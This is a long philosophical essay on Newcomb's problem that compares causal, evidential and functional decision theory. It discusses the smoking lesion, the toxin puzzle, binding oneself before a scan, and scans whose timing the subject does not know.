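Gibbard and Harper, who favour two-boxing, reply that the Predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers mostly faced an empty box, while one-boxers mostly faced a full one. Among people who faced the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more, so each one-boxer could have done better. Yudkowsky illustrates the reply with a superintelligence that pays people for believing the sky is green, which would make the believers rich without making their belief true.

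This reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational, and causal decision theorists support the assumption with medical cases that have the same structure. In the best-known case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the cancer strikes 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of those without it.

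If exactly the people with the lesion smoked, the evidential values would be $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as for taking one box and taking both. Yet almost everybody agrees that one should smoke, because abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. In Neal's version, a dying smoker who is asked "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Causal decision theorists conclude that leaving the $1,000 is as pointless as abstaining.

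Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can design a problem to reward any foolish rule. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A Predictor could pay exactly the people who follow that rule, but it would have to respond to how people decide, whereas Newcomb's Predictor responds only to the decision it expects. Someone who one-boxes gets the million if the Predictor expected it, whether they did so because of evidential reasoning or a religious objection to greed. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the problem punishes two-boxers, whatever their reasoning, and does not punish rationality.

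That seems a good answer to the charge of rigging, but it doesn't address the causal decision theorist's objection that the Predictor has already made its prediction when the subject chooses. To answer that objection, Yudkowsky and Soares need some sense in which the prediction depends on the later decision.

### Evaluating the procedure instead of the act

Nozick, himself a two-boxer, challenged one-boxers to justify ignoring dominance in his puzzle while following it in the medical cases. Yudkowsky sees a clue in the fact that causal decision theorists would gladly bind themselves to one-box before the Predictor examines them, but would see no point in binding themselves not to smoke. He and Soares attribute this to the fact that the Predictor, unlike the lesion in the smoking case, models the subject's decision.

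Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 represents the subject's decision as the output of a computation, and its causal diagrams can include other things that depend on the same output. Functional decision theory later took a similar approach. On this view, the subject should ask what would follow if the procedure she is now using to decide, given this situation, had the output "one box", rather than what would follow if her hand reached for one box.

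Two calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Both displays depend on the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. A subject and a Predictor with an accurate model of her are related in roughly the same way. If she supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she must also suppose that the Predictor's model did so yesterday, so the box is 99 percent likely to be full. If she supposes "both boxes", it is 99 percent likely to be empty. She therefore takes one box. An imperfect model weakens this dependence but does not remove it.

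In the smoking case nothing models her. She supposes first that her procedure has the output "smoke" and then that it has the output "abstain", and her chance of cancer is the same both times, so she smokes. The theory thus agrees with evidential decision theory about Newcomb's boxes and with causal decision theory about cigarettes:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent |
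|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Both boxes | Smoke | Both boxes |
| Evidential decision theory, on the usual understanding | One box | Abstain | Both boxes |
| Functional decision theory | One box | Smoke | One box |

Functional and evidential reasoning differ most in the last column. Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are among the few who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million. Their reason makes sense for a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to everything the subject might see. An accurate Predictor gives a visible million to people whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when they see one, and withholds it from people who would take both. The policy therefore pays very well, but a subject who already sees the million gives up $1,000 for certain by following it.

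Functional decision theory has its own difficulty, which is that the subject must reason about an impossibility. She compares what would follow if her decision procedure gave one output or another, but a fixed procedure has only one output for a given input. At least one of her suppositions is therefore as impossible as a different sum for 6288 + 1048. She needs a principled way to work out what would follow from it, including what else in the world would change. It is natural to suppose that the Predictor's model would change if it is a near copy of her reasoning, but this is much less clear if the Predictor knows only her age and birthplace.

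### When the subject already knows her inclination

Evidential decision theorists have another way to avoid the unwelcome advice not to smoke, called the tickle defence, which Eells developed in the early 1980s. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the "tickle". Someone who notices the craving already has the evidence about the lesion that smoking would give her. Given the craving, her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so evidential decision theory no longer gives her a reason not to.

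The same reasoning can overturn one-boxing. Imagine a Predictor who goes entirely by the subject's first inclination on hearing the rules, and suppose that nine people in ten end up following their first inclination. To an onlooker, her choice is good evidence about the box. But if she remembers that she first leaned towards one box, she can conclude that the million is there, and taking both gets her $1,001,000. If she first leaned towards two, the box is empty and taking both at least gets her $1,000. In symbols, for either act A,

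Pr(full | A and inclination) = Pr(full | inclination),

and evidential decision theory joins causal decision theory in favour of both boxes.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, suspects that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment were in this position. He argues that if they believed the MIT program detected their initial inclinations, even an evidential decision theorist in their place should have taken both boxes, despite the impressive record the experimenters quoted. Neal accepts the argument but sees little reason to believe participants thought the program worked that way.

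The tickle defence works against a state reading if the subject can notice the state in herself. It fails if she cannot, as when the Predictor relies on a gene variant that she has never been tested for and that affects her choice without causing a feeling she can recognise. It also fails against a good act forecast, which already allows for her second thoughts, so her final choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

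Neal adds a case in which there is no tickle to notice, because the common cause, a lesion, affects a person's decision rule. Everyone in his story wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer, and everyone knows that smoking itself is harmless. Some people reason causally and smoke, others reason evidentially and abstain, and the lesion makes causal reasoning more likely. Both groups have the same craving and beliefs, so a woman learns which group she belongs to only by deciding.

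Ahmed has called this kind of influence absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also raise smoking among people who had never heard of its link with cancer, and it could not do that through their decision rule. Neal answers by imagining a population in which everybody has heard of the link. Eells objected that rational people all use the same rule, whatever lesions they have. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about the rule for the 57 years since Nozick's paper, so at least some of them must be wrong. Neal admits that his story is far-fetched, but Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Its rules fix what the subject wants and what she believes about the set-up, so people who choose differently must differ in how they decide or how well they do it.

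### Could anyone really face this choice?

Some philosophers think nobody could face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that there is "no conceivable kind of situation" with all the features the puzzle seems to require. Ahmed calls it science fiction. José Luis Bermúdez's reason is close to the tickle defence. In a realistic case, as Gallow summarises him, the subject can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she decides. Her act then gives her no further evidence about it, so the two theories agree and the case is not a Newcomb problem in his sense. He challenged others to describe a Newcomb problem fully and to explain how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires.

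Neal's paper takes up the challenge with its Predictor who forecasts from how often each group of people one-boxes. The groups can rest on facts as ordinary as height or having taken a philosophy course. The awkward part is finding the rates of one-boxing, since people may not do with real money what they say they would do in a survey, and what they do may depend on how accurate they think the Predictor is. Neal's Predictor gets around this with some deceit:

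1. It tells a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with a Predictor of, say, 70 percent accuracy, and backs this up with faked evidence, perhaps bribed witnesses.
2. It counts how many in each group take one box, and works out whether those rates would allow 70 percent accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.
3. If they would not, it recruits new people, announces a lower figure and counts again.
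4. Once the announced accuracy is one it can achieve, it starts making genuine predictions.

After a while, participants believe a figure that is true, and they have good evidence for it. Neal concedes that the process might settle only at 50 percent, where the predictions are useless, but he thinks this is unlikely. He also expects that cost and ethics will stop anyone from trying it.

A participant might still think herself unusual. Neal calculates how accurate she should expect the prediction about her to be, using examples with two groups and an announced accuracy of 70 percent. If the groups are equally large and she knows nothing that distinguishes them, she should also expect 70 percent. If she knows that she belongs to a group containing a fifth of the population, and thinks every rate of one-boxing equally likely in advance, the figure falls to about 63 percent. In his most lopsided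 example, she also has strong expectations about how each group behaves, and the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.287 if she two-boxes. Even then, the two probabilities add up to 1.056, more than the 1.001 that evidential one-boxing requires.

This seems to meet Bermúdez's challenge for Predictors of modest accuracy. It requires the subject's ignorance, but a Predictor can keep her ignorant by keeping its groups secret, so that the information is not readily available. Mackie is harder to answer because he had a highly accurate Predictor in mind. Neal agrees that groups would never yield near-perfect predictions, which he thinks would require simulating the subject's thoughts.

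### Neal's case for taking both boxes

If somebody did build such a facility, Neal would take both boxes, and he argues for this through a simpler, "impersonal" variant. The Predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto, and fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would take one. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. A participant who considers both equally likely, and herself typical, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, the probability that most others would too is

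(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

One-boxing then has an evidential value of $800,000 and two-boxing has one of $201,000, as in an ordinary Newcomb problem with R at 0.8. But everyone in Toronto faces the same box contents, so the city's two-boxers all leave with exactly $1,000 more than its one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply there.

An evidential decision theorist could reply by comparing people across cities, not just within Toronto. If one city has 80 percent one-boxers and full boxes, and another of equal size has 20 percent one-boxers and empty boxes, one-boxers average $800,000 over both cities and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers are ahead in each city. The argument from wealth depends on whom one compares. Causal decision theorists compare people who faced the same boxes, while evidential decision theorists compare everyone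 who might, for all the subject knows, have been in her place. The variant does make the first comparison look more natural, since it is hard to see how one Torontonian's choice could put money in everybody's box.

Functional decision theory does not clearly favour either choice here. Neal's Predictor works from correlations and does not model anyone's reasoning, so the case seems similar to the lesion, which suggests taking both boxes. But the prediction is based on what other people decided, and if enough of them reasoned as the subject does, her procedure and theirs may count as the same function, which would favour taking one box.

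For the standard Newcomb problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Predictor is right 80 percent of the time, and for all the subject knows, it uses church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or what people order in local restaurants. Each possibility explains the Predictor's accuracy by common causes, and in each, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Neal concludes that she should take both even though she doesn't know which explanation is true. He suspects that one-boxers overlook this because there are so many possibilities, whereas the lesion case has only two.

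Neal supports the conclusion with a case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the common cause is a gene. The subject can pay $500 for a test that reveals which variant she has, and therefore what is in the box. Whatever the result, both theories would then favour two-boxing, so Neal thinks she should save the $500 and take both boxes straight away. Ahmed denies that this follows. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so she faces a different problem afterwards and may rationally choose differently.

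Ahmed's reply is consistent, and Neal's realistic detail doesn't refute it. The step from "both boxes on either result" to "both boxes now" uses the dominance principle again. Someone who rejected that principle when the Predictor was mysterious can also reject it when the Predictor keeps a list of who eats spaghetti.

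## What difference does it make whether the scan is still to come or already over?

In Neal's facility, the subject starts deliberating after the Predictor has finished examining her, when nothing she decides can affect what is in the boxes. If the scan were still to come, her decision could affect the prediction, and even a causal decision theorist would want to be someone who takes one box. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, concludes that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. This position is awkward because it is hard to intend something you expect to have no reason to do.

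### Two stages

Burgess proposed in 2004 that Newcomb's problem has two stages, separated by the moment when the Predictor has all the information it will use. Before that moment, the subject can influence whether the million goes into the opaque box, and she should commit to one-boxing. Afterwards she can't, and she should take both boxes. A subject who has left the examination room for good is therefore in the second stage even if the Predictor has not yet touched the money.

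Causal decision theory supports both pieces of advice. Suppose R is 0.9 and the subject can bind herself before the scan, so that she will certainly take one box. Binding herself causes the Predictor to expect one box with probability 0.9, so it is worth $900,000. If she stays free, she will later take both boxes, and the Predictor will probably foresee this, so staying free is worth $101,000. The evidential calculation gives the same figures, but here the probabilities describe the effects of her action. A causal decision theorist should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 to bind herself. After the scan, the dominance argument applies, so if she is still free, she should take both boxes.

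The two instructions are hard to follow one after the other. If the subject accepts the advice for the second stage, she expects to take both boxes, and it is unclear how she could have committed herself to taking one. Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, describes a player in this situation as tormented. She wants a one-boxer's temperament, to improve her chances of a full box, and then an unplanned change of temperament when she chooses. The change has to be unplanned because someone who plans to take both boxes is not a one-boxer.

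### Ways of binding oneself

The subject can escape this difficulty by making two-boxing impossible or unattractive. Yudkowsky imagines people who have gained the ability to make resolutions they cannot later reconsider. A contract would also work. Suppose that before the scan she signs an agreement to forfeit $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 less than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty, so causal decision theory favours one-boxing even in the second stage. The penalty must be larger than k but can be much smaller than M.

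A commitment can influence the Predictor only if the Predictor detects it. Yudkowsky discusses a game from Edward McClennen in which the player who moves second always gains by replying selfishly. The first player foresees this and protects himself, which leaves the second player with 2 points. If she could bind herself to cooperate, she would get 3, or perhaps 2.8 if binding herself took away 0.2 points. But if the first player doesn't know about her resolution and protects himself anyway, she gets only 1. A subject facing a brain scan has an advantage over this player, since the scan may detect a resolution she has told nobody about.

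### The toxin puzzle

Kavka designed his puzzle so that the subject cannot use outside help. A billionaire will pay her $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and she would gladly put up with that for the money.

She first thinks of collecting the million without drinking the toxin. She then realises that if this is still her plan at midnight, she will not intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect this. Next she considers drinking it, but the money will either be in her account by 10 a.m. or not, and drinking hours later cannot affect that. So she decides to form the intention tonight and change her mind after midnight. This fails too, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink the toxin and at most, in Kavka's phrase, intends to intend to drink it.

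Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or signing away all her assets to her least favourite political party. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would work only if she were one of the unusual people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises.

Kavka explains this by saying that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. If it were an inner command, she could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But she has strong reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink, and she cannot intend at will any more than she can believe at will. Kavka thinks that in such a case she must act irrationally, fail to form an intention that would benefit her, or lose her correct belief that she can be paid without drinking.

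A causal decision theorist who faces an announced scan in Newcomb's problem has the same trouble if she cannot bind herself. An evidential decision theorist does not, because she expects to still favour one box when the boxes are in front of her, so she can sincerely intend to take one. The toxin puzzle is harder for her. In Kavka's account, the subject looks for evidence that past winners drank the toxin, but learns that she is the first to receive the offer, or that past winners drank less often than past losers. Drinking would then not be evidence that she had won the money, so on both theories she should not drink.

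### A resolve that lapses after the scan

Kavka's scanner reads only the subject's state at midnight. If she sincerely intends at that moment to drink the toxin, but realises at breakfast that drinking it will gain her nothing and so doesn't, she keeps the million and stays well. This is the best result available to her, but she cannot plan it. Similarly, if the Predictor in Newcomb's problem read only intentions, a subject who intended to take one box when scanned but later changed her mind and took both would leave with $1,001,000.

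An act forecast would remove this opportunity. Suppose the billionaire pays the people he expects to drink, and knows that four out of five people who intend at midnight to drink give up the idea by the afternoon. If he can't tell which of them will give it up, he should expect each of them not to drink, and pay none of them. If he can tell, he should pay only the one in five who will drink.

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) describe a "second-guessing-one-boxer" who convinces herself that she will take one box. At the last moment, she reasons that since she was convinced, the oracle must have been too, so the million is there and she can take both boxes. They reply, as Nozick did to the magazine's readers, that the oracle would foresee her change of heart. They think the oracle would still be right 99 percent of the time even if everyone tried the trick.

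That follows if the oracle forecasts acts, but a record of 99 percent does not prove that it does. If one person in a hundred changes her mind after the scan, an oracle that reads states perfectly will also be right 99 percent of the time, and it will be wrong only about the people who changed their minds. A subject who knows only the record cannot tell whether the oracle forecasts acts or reads states. If it reads states and she has changed her mind since the scan, the 99 percent figure does not apply to her.

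### Is it inconsistent to want to be bound?

Yudkowsky's objection to causal decision theory begins with a causal decision theorist who would pay for a device that binds her to take one box. Someone who takes one box without the device has the same prospects and keeps the money. If the causal decision theorist wants to be someone who will take one box, it seems that she would be better off with a decision procedure that leads her to do that anyway. Yudkowsky asks whether she is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she plans to do one thing and later prefers another.

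The usual example of such inconsistency is Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. A causal decision theorist can answer that her preferences never change. Both before and after the scan, she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. She binds herself to influence the Predictor, and stops wanting to be bound after the scan because she can no longer influence it. Deciding to take one box puts money in the opaque box only if she decides before the scan, so it is reasonable for her to treat early and late decisions differently.

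Yudkowsky replies with a test he calls time-invariance. He suggests that if people who choose an act get the same outcome no matter when they decided on it, preferring to decide early is a sign of inconsistency. People who bound themselves to one-box and those who chose one box on the spot both usually find the million, because the Predictor foresees both. The causal decision theorist objects that only the first group did anything to bring this about. Yudkowsky admits that his argument "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement" and does not press it further at that point.

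He also gives a case, Newcomb's Soda, in which an evidential decision theorist would want to bind herself:

1. An experimenter gives half the participants a Chocolate Soda and half a Vanilla Soda, without telling them which. Each soda creates an unconscious desire for ice cream of its own flavour.
2. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, whatever they eat.
3. Each participant then chooses an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla receives an extra $1,000.
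4. Of past participants who ate chocolate, 90 percent had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and of those who ate vanilla, 90 percent had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

When she stands in front of the ice cream, chocolate has an evidential value of $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, so she chooses chocolate. But if she can bind herself before she drinks, her choice of flavour is no evidence about which soda she will get. Vanilla is therefore worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she should bind herself to eat vanilla. She can defend the switch by saying that the same choice is evidence of different things at different times. Yudkowsky thinks that if this is a poor excuse, so is the causal decision theorist's appeal to different effects at different times.

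He tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three would have taken one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is small, but the three one-boxers weren't following evidential decision theory.

The comparison seems fair as an argument against someone who accepts one excuse and rejects the other. It works less well against a causal decision theorist, who never thought that news was a reason for choosing. It also doesn't answer her complaint about time-invariance. The test compares people who ended up taking one box, but a subject who reaches the second stage without a commitment wants to know what she can still gain. She can't go back and join those who bound themselves.

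### Agents that rewrite themselves

A computer program might be able to change how it decides, instead of binding itself for a single choice. Yudkowsky claims that a causal decision-maker that could do this would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. *Son of CDT* (causal decision theory), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the successor that a causal agent would write if it expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem.

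Critics object that this successor would take one box only when the rewrite could have influenced the prediction. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7 p.m. If a Predictor examines it at 8, the new code affects the prediction, so the agent has reason to write code that takes one box. But it may also meet a Predictor who examined it at 6, and the new code can't affect what that Predictor learned. By causal reasoning, the best code therefore takes one box when the prediction is based on information from after the rewrite, and both boxes otherwise.

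If there is any chance that the agent will meet the 6 o'clock Predictor, it does better to include the exception than to write simply "take one box". The exception gains it $1,000 if it meets that Predictor, and costs it nothing against the 8 o'clock Predictor, who predicts only what the agent will do with the boxes that the 8 o'clock Predictor fills. The time at which a Predictor does its calculations is irrelevant, so one working at midnight from a copy of the agent made at 6 would still fall under the exception.

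If the 6 o'clock Predictor can foresee the rewrite and the exception in it, it leaves its box empty. The successor then gets $1,000 from this Predictor and $1,000,000 from an equally accurate one that examined it at 8 o'clock. Critics say this shows that the successor has inherited the original mistake. A causal decision theorist can reply that at 7 p.m. the agent could not change the earlier forecast, so writing code to leave the $1,000 would only have made it poorer.

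The rewriting argument therefore supports less than Yudkowsky's charge suggests. It shows that a causal agent who expects a scan has reason to want a different procedure, but that procedure would only implement Burgess's advice. Showing that the agent should want to one-box against every accurate Predictor would require a separate argument for one-boxing after the scan.

### Was the choice already made before the scan?

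Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box without any binding device. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers sounded self-pitying when they complained that the Predictor rewards irrationality. He separates the decision, a state of mind that ends in an intention, from the act it causes. A decision can also change other things, such as someone's expression or the reading of a brain scanner.

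If the decision comes before the scan, it causes both the prediction and the act. The subject should then compare the effects of deciding on one box with those of deciding on two, and deciding on one very probably gets her the million. Spohn insists that this reasoning is causal and that nothing influences the past. He still recommends smoking when a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused the cancer, the smoker would have a reason not to have it.

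Spohn solves the toxin puzzle in the same way. In his version the reward is $10,000 and the illness lasts a few hours. The subject decides before midnight to drink the toxin, because the money outweighs the illness, and the next day she drinks it without further thought. Spohn holds that someone who has decided cannot even think that she might reconsider. He accepts that a woman may sincerely intend to marry and no longer want to two weeks later. But in his view she cannot expect to change her mind when she makes her promise, because someone who expects to decide again has not yet decided.

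Spohn and Kavka thus agree that no one can really intend to do something while planning to change her mind about it. They disagree about whether someone who has seen that drinking gains her nothing can still settle before midnight whether to drink. Spohn's diagrams show what it would be rational for her to decide if she can, but whether she can depends on her psychology.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn because the subject may first hear the rules when she is standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The comparison seems strained, since anyone can say at once whether there are polar bears in Africa, while people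 who have thought about Newcomb's problem for years still disagree.

Viger and colleagues propose what they call a friendly amendment. They treat a decision as a process that runs from the interview with the oracle to the final choice, during which the subject may change her mind several times. She counts as rational only if her intentions and beliefs fit together over time. They compare the process to a golf swing. The golfer follows through after the ball has left, but if she intends to stop her swing at impact, she will hit bad shots. Similarly, they say, the subject has to be disposed to take one box and then do so.

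They agree that some players should take both boxes. If the contestant falls ill and a friend whom the oracle never interviewed takes her place, the friend should take both, because the friend's choice has no connection with the prediction.

Neal objects that Spohn and Viger et al. both contradict the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. As he states the problem, participants are free to do this after the scan, in an everyday sense of "free" that does not require their choices to be undetermined. He also criticises Peter Slezak's proposal to predict choices from electrical signals in the brain that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, calling it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice.

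This objection is more damaging to Spohn, who needs the decision to be complete before the scan. Viger and colleagues can accept that people reconsider, because they think a good oracle foresees it. It is harder for them to explain why the subject should still follow through after the scan. In golf, intending to stop the swing early spoils the shot, but if a golfer swings normally and a shout makes her stop after she has hit the ball, it flies just as far. The analogy supports sincerely intending, until the scan is over, to take one box, as Burgess also advises, but it gives no reason to leave the $1,000 afterwards.

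The analogy is even weaker when the scan took place years earlier, as in Gallow's story. Viger and colleagues reply that the Predictor can follow a chain of causes leading to the choice, even if only the last of them are part of the subject's thinking. Such a chain could explain an accurate forecast, but at the time of the scan the subject had not begun the process that Viger and colleagues compare to a swing.

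## What changes when the scan is secret and the subject cannot tell when it happens?

Burgess advises the subject to commit herself to one box before the scan and to take both boxes after it. She can follow this advice only if she knows whether the scan has happened. If the Predictor keeps the time secret, she may commit too late to affect the prediction and lose $1,000. But if she waits to find out, the Predictor may scan her before she commits.

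Decision theorists seem to have written no paper devoted to scans whose timing the subject cannot detect. The closest discussions concern a Predictor that might not act until after the subject has chosen. Causal and evidential decision theory still have fairly clear implications for such scans.

### Four subjects

What a causal decision theorist has reason to do in Newcomb's problem depends on what she knows about the scan, and on whether the Predictor reads her present intention or forecasts her final choice:

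| What the subject knows | State reading | Act forecast |
|---|---|---|
| She suspects nothing | Nothing special | Nothing special |
| The scan is still to come, and she knows when | Sincerely intend to take one box at that time | Bind herself to one box before that time |
| There is a scan, but she does not know when | Form the intention now and keep it until she knows the scan is over | Bind herself now, unless the scan is almost certainly over |
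| The scan is over | Take both boxes | Take both boxes |

An evidential decision theorist differs mainly in the last row. She still takes one box if the Predictor uses an act forecast. If it uses a state reading, she takes both boxes as long as she remembers what she intended, even if she wavered and cannot tell which day the Predictor scanned her. For example, if a perfectly accurate scan might have happened on any of 30 days, and she intended to take one box on 20 of them, the opaque box is full with probability 2/3 whatever she takes now.

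Secrecy makes the most difference when the Predictor reads the subject's state. Her resolve then has to last only until the scan, so if she knows when the scan will happen, she knows how long she has to keep it. If the Predictor instead forecasts her act, the time of the scan matters to her only as a deadline for binding herself.

Suppose the Predictor reads intentions perfectly and scans a subject on a random day in a 30-day month. If she knows that the scan is on day 12, she needs to intend to take only one box on that day. She can then change her mind, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. If she doesn't know the day and changes her mind after day 12, there is a 12/30 chance that the scan happened while she still intended to take one box, so her expected payoff from taking both is $401,000. Each extra day of keeping that intention would have raised her expected payoff by about $33,000.

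She therefore has reason to stay resolved all month, but she may not be able to. As in the toxin puzzle, she cannot easily intend to take one box if she expects to have no reason to do so when the time comes. This difficulty remains when the time of the scan is secret, as long as she knows the scan will be over before she chooses. Secrecy may even make her task harder, because sincerely intending to take one box for an hour might be enough for a scan at midnight but not for one that could come at any time in the month.

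### Binding oneself without knowing the time

If the subject can bind herself irrevocably, she only has to decide whether doing so is worth the risk that the scan is already over; she does not need to keep up an intention. Let q be her probability that the scan has not happened yet. Suppose binding is free and she will take both boxes if she stays unbound.

- If the scan is still to come, binding is worth RM and staying free is worth k + (1 − R)M. She gains (2R − 1)M − k by binding.
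- If the scan is over, she can no longer affect the opaque box. She loses k by binding.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected gain of

q[(2R − 1)M − k] − (1 − q)k = q(2R − 1)M − k,

so binding pays when q(2R − 1)M > k.

With R at 0.9 and the classic sums, binding pays if q exceeds 0.00125, or one chance in 800. With $3 against a sure $1, q must exceed about 0.42. When q is 1, the inequality becomes the condition for evidential one-boxing, (2R − 1)M > k. If R is only 0.6 in the $3 game, binding never pays, even for someone who is certain that the scan is still to come.

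These illustrative figures assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, that the subject will face the boxes exactly once, that the Predictor is equally accurate about bound and unbound people, and that the scan can detect that she has bound herself. A Predictor like Neal's, which might have only her height and birthplace to go on, would make the same forecast whether or not she had bound herself. More generally, 2R − 1 in the formula stands for how much binding raises the probability that the Predictor expects one box. If the Predictor cannot detect binding, this is zero, and binding only costs her k.

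Not knowing the time also gives her a reason to hurry. Suppose the Predictor will scan her at a random moment this year and she will choose the following January. On the first day of the year, q is 1 and binding is worth $799,000. At the start of July, if she has learned nothing more, q is about 0.5 and binding is worth about $399,000. Each day of delay costs her roughly $2,200. Someone who knows that the scan will be on 31 December can wait until the 30th and lose nothing. With the classic sums, binding remains worthwhile for the uninformed subject until about eleven hours before the end of the year. In the $3 game, it stops being worthwhile around the end of July.

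She may also doubt that the Predictor exists, in which case she has to multiply the expected gain by the probability that the game is real. Free binding is still worthwhile at the same values of q, but binding that costs money may not be. Someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance of meeting Newcomb's Predictor, with the scan still to come, should pay at most about 80 cents to bind herself.

### Commitments with an exception

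The subject could improve on a plain commitment by adding an exception. She might sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 if she takes both boxes, unless the Predictor scanned her before she signed. Arbital describes a causal agent that rewrites itself into a successor with a similar exception for Predictors that examined the agent before the rewrite.

The exception helps her only if she learns the time of the scan before she chooses. If the Predictor never reveals it, she needs one rule that covers both possibilities, and the inequality for binding applies again, with q at the value it had when she committed. With the classic sums, she should nearly always commit to taking one box.

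Secrecy can therefore change what a causal agent eventually does. Suppose a Predictor scanned the agent an hour before the agent rewrote itself. The successor takes both boxes if it knows this, but only one if it doesn't know and q was above 0.00125 at the time of the rewrite. In the second case it leaves the $1,000, although the rewrite came too late to influence this Predictor, because the rule for taking both boxes depends on when the scan happened, which the successor doesn't know.

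### After the Predictor has filled the boxes

Once the subject knows that the Predictor has filled the boxes and cannot change them, q is zero. If she is still unbound, causal decision theory then favours taking both boxes, even if the scan was secret and she never learned its date. The condition for evidential one-boxing does not include q, so an evidential decision theorist who favours one box against an act forecast favours it at every stage.

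People do not always separate the stages. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post about teaching the puzzle, Schwarz reports that few one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where evidential decision theory favours taking both. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely the million was there. Schwarz thinks this argument is most convincing when the subject knows before the prediction that she will face the problem.

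Schwarz also distinguishes being bound from deciding. On this view, a bound subject who takes one box makes no decision at that moment, because she carries out her plan without consulting her present information and goals. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box even though she could not rationally decide to take it then. If so, and if a causal reasoner knows when she chooses that the boxes' contents are already fixed, a secret scan can lead her to one-box only through what she did earlier.

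### When the Predictor may not have moved yet

The subject might still not know, while choosing, whether the boxes' contents are already fixed. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes a Predictor that either has already predicted her choice and filled the box or left it empty, or will wait to see what she takes and put in the million only if she took one box. In about half of cases like hers, it acts before she chooses.

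Bostrom adds a further complication, but the simpler version already gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the Predictor has not moved yet, and that her choice has no bearing on p. If the Predictor has already moved, taking one box costs her k, whether the box is full or empty. If it has not, taking one box gets her M instead of k. The expected gain from one-boxing is

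p(M − k) − (1 − p)k = pM − k.

At p = 0.5 this comes to $499,000. She doesn't need to commit herself in advance or treat her choice as evidence, because the choice itself may determine what goes into the box.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, analyses this uncertainty as a game between the subject and the Predictor. The subject one-boxes if p is at least k/M, which is 0.001 with the classic sums. This matches the threshold for binding when R is 1, because a Predictor that watches the choice cannot be wrong.

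In Weber's game the Predictor knows the subject's value of p and wants to be right, so it can predict her choice without scanning her brain. If p is below the threshold, it expects her to take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty; if p is above the threshold, it fills the box. EPFL's *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved!*, an account of the paper from Weber's university, points out that the sceptical subject does badly as a result. The surer she is that the Predictor cannot act after her choice, the more reason she has to take both boxes. The Predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so she gets only $1,000.

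Weber's threshold changes if the subject dislikes risk. Suppose she values a sum of money at its square root. If she thinks a Predictor that moved first would have filled the box, one box is the safe choice, and she takes it if p is above about 0.0005. If she thinks it would have left the box empty, taking both is the safe choice because it guarantees $1,000, and she takes only one if p is above about 0.03. For a subject who likes risk, the two thresholds swap order. If p is between them, that subject takes both boxes when she expects a full one and one box when she expects an empty one, so a Predictor that moves first is wrong whether it fills the box or leaves it empty.

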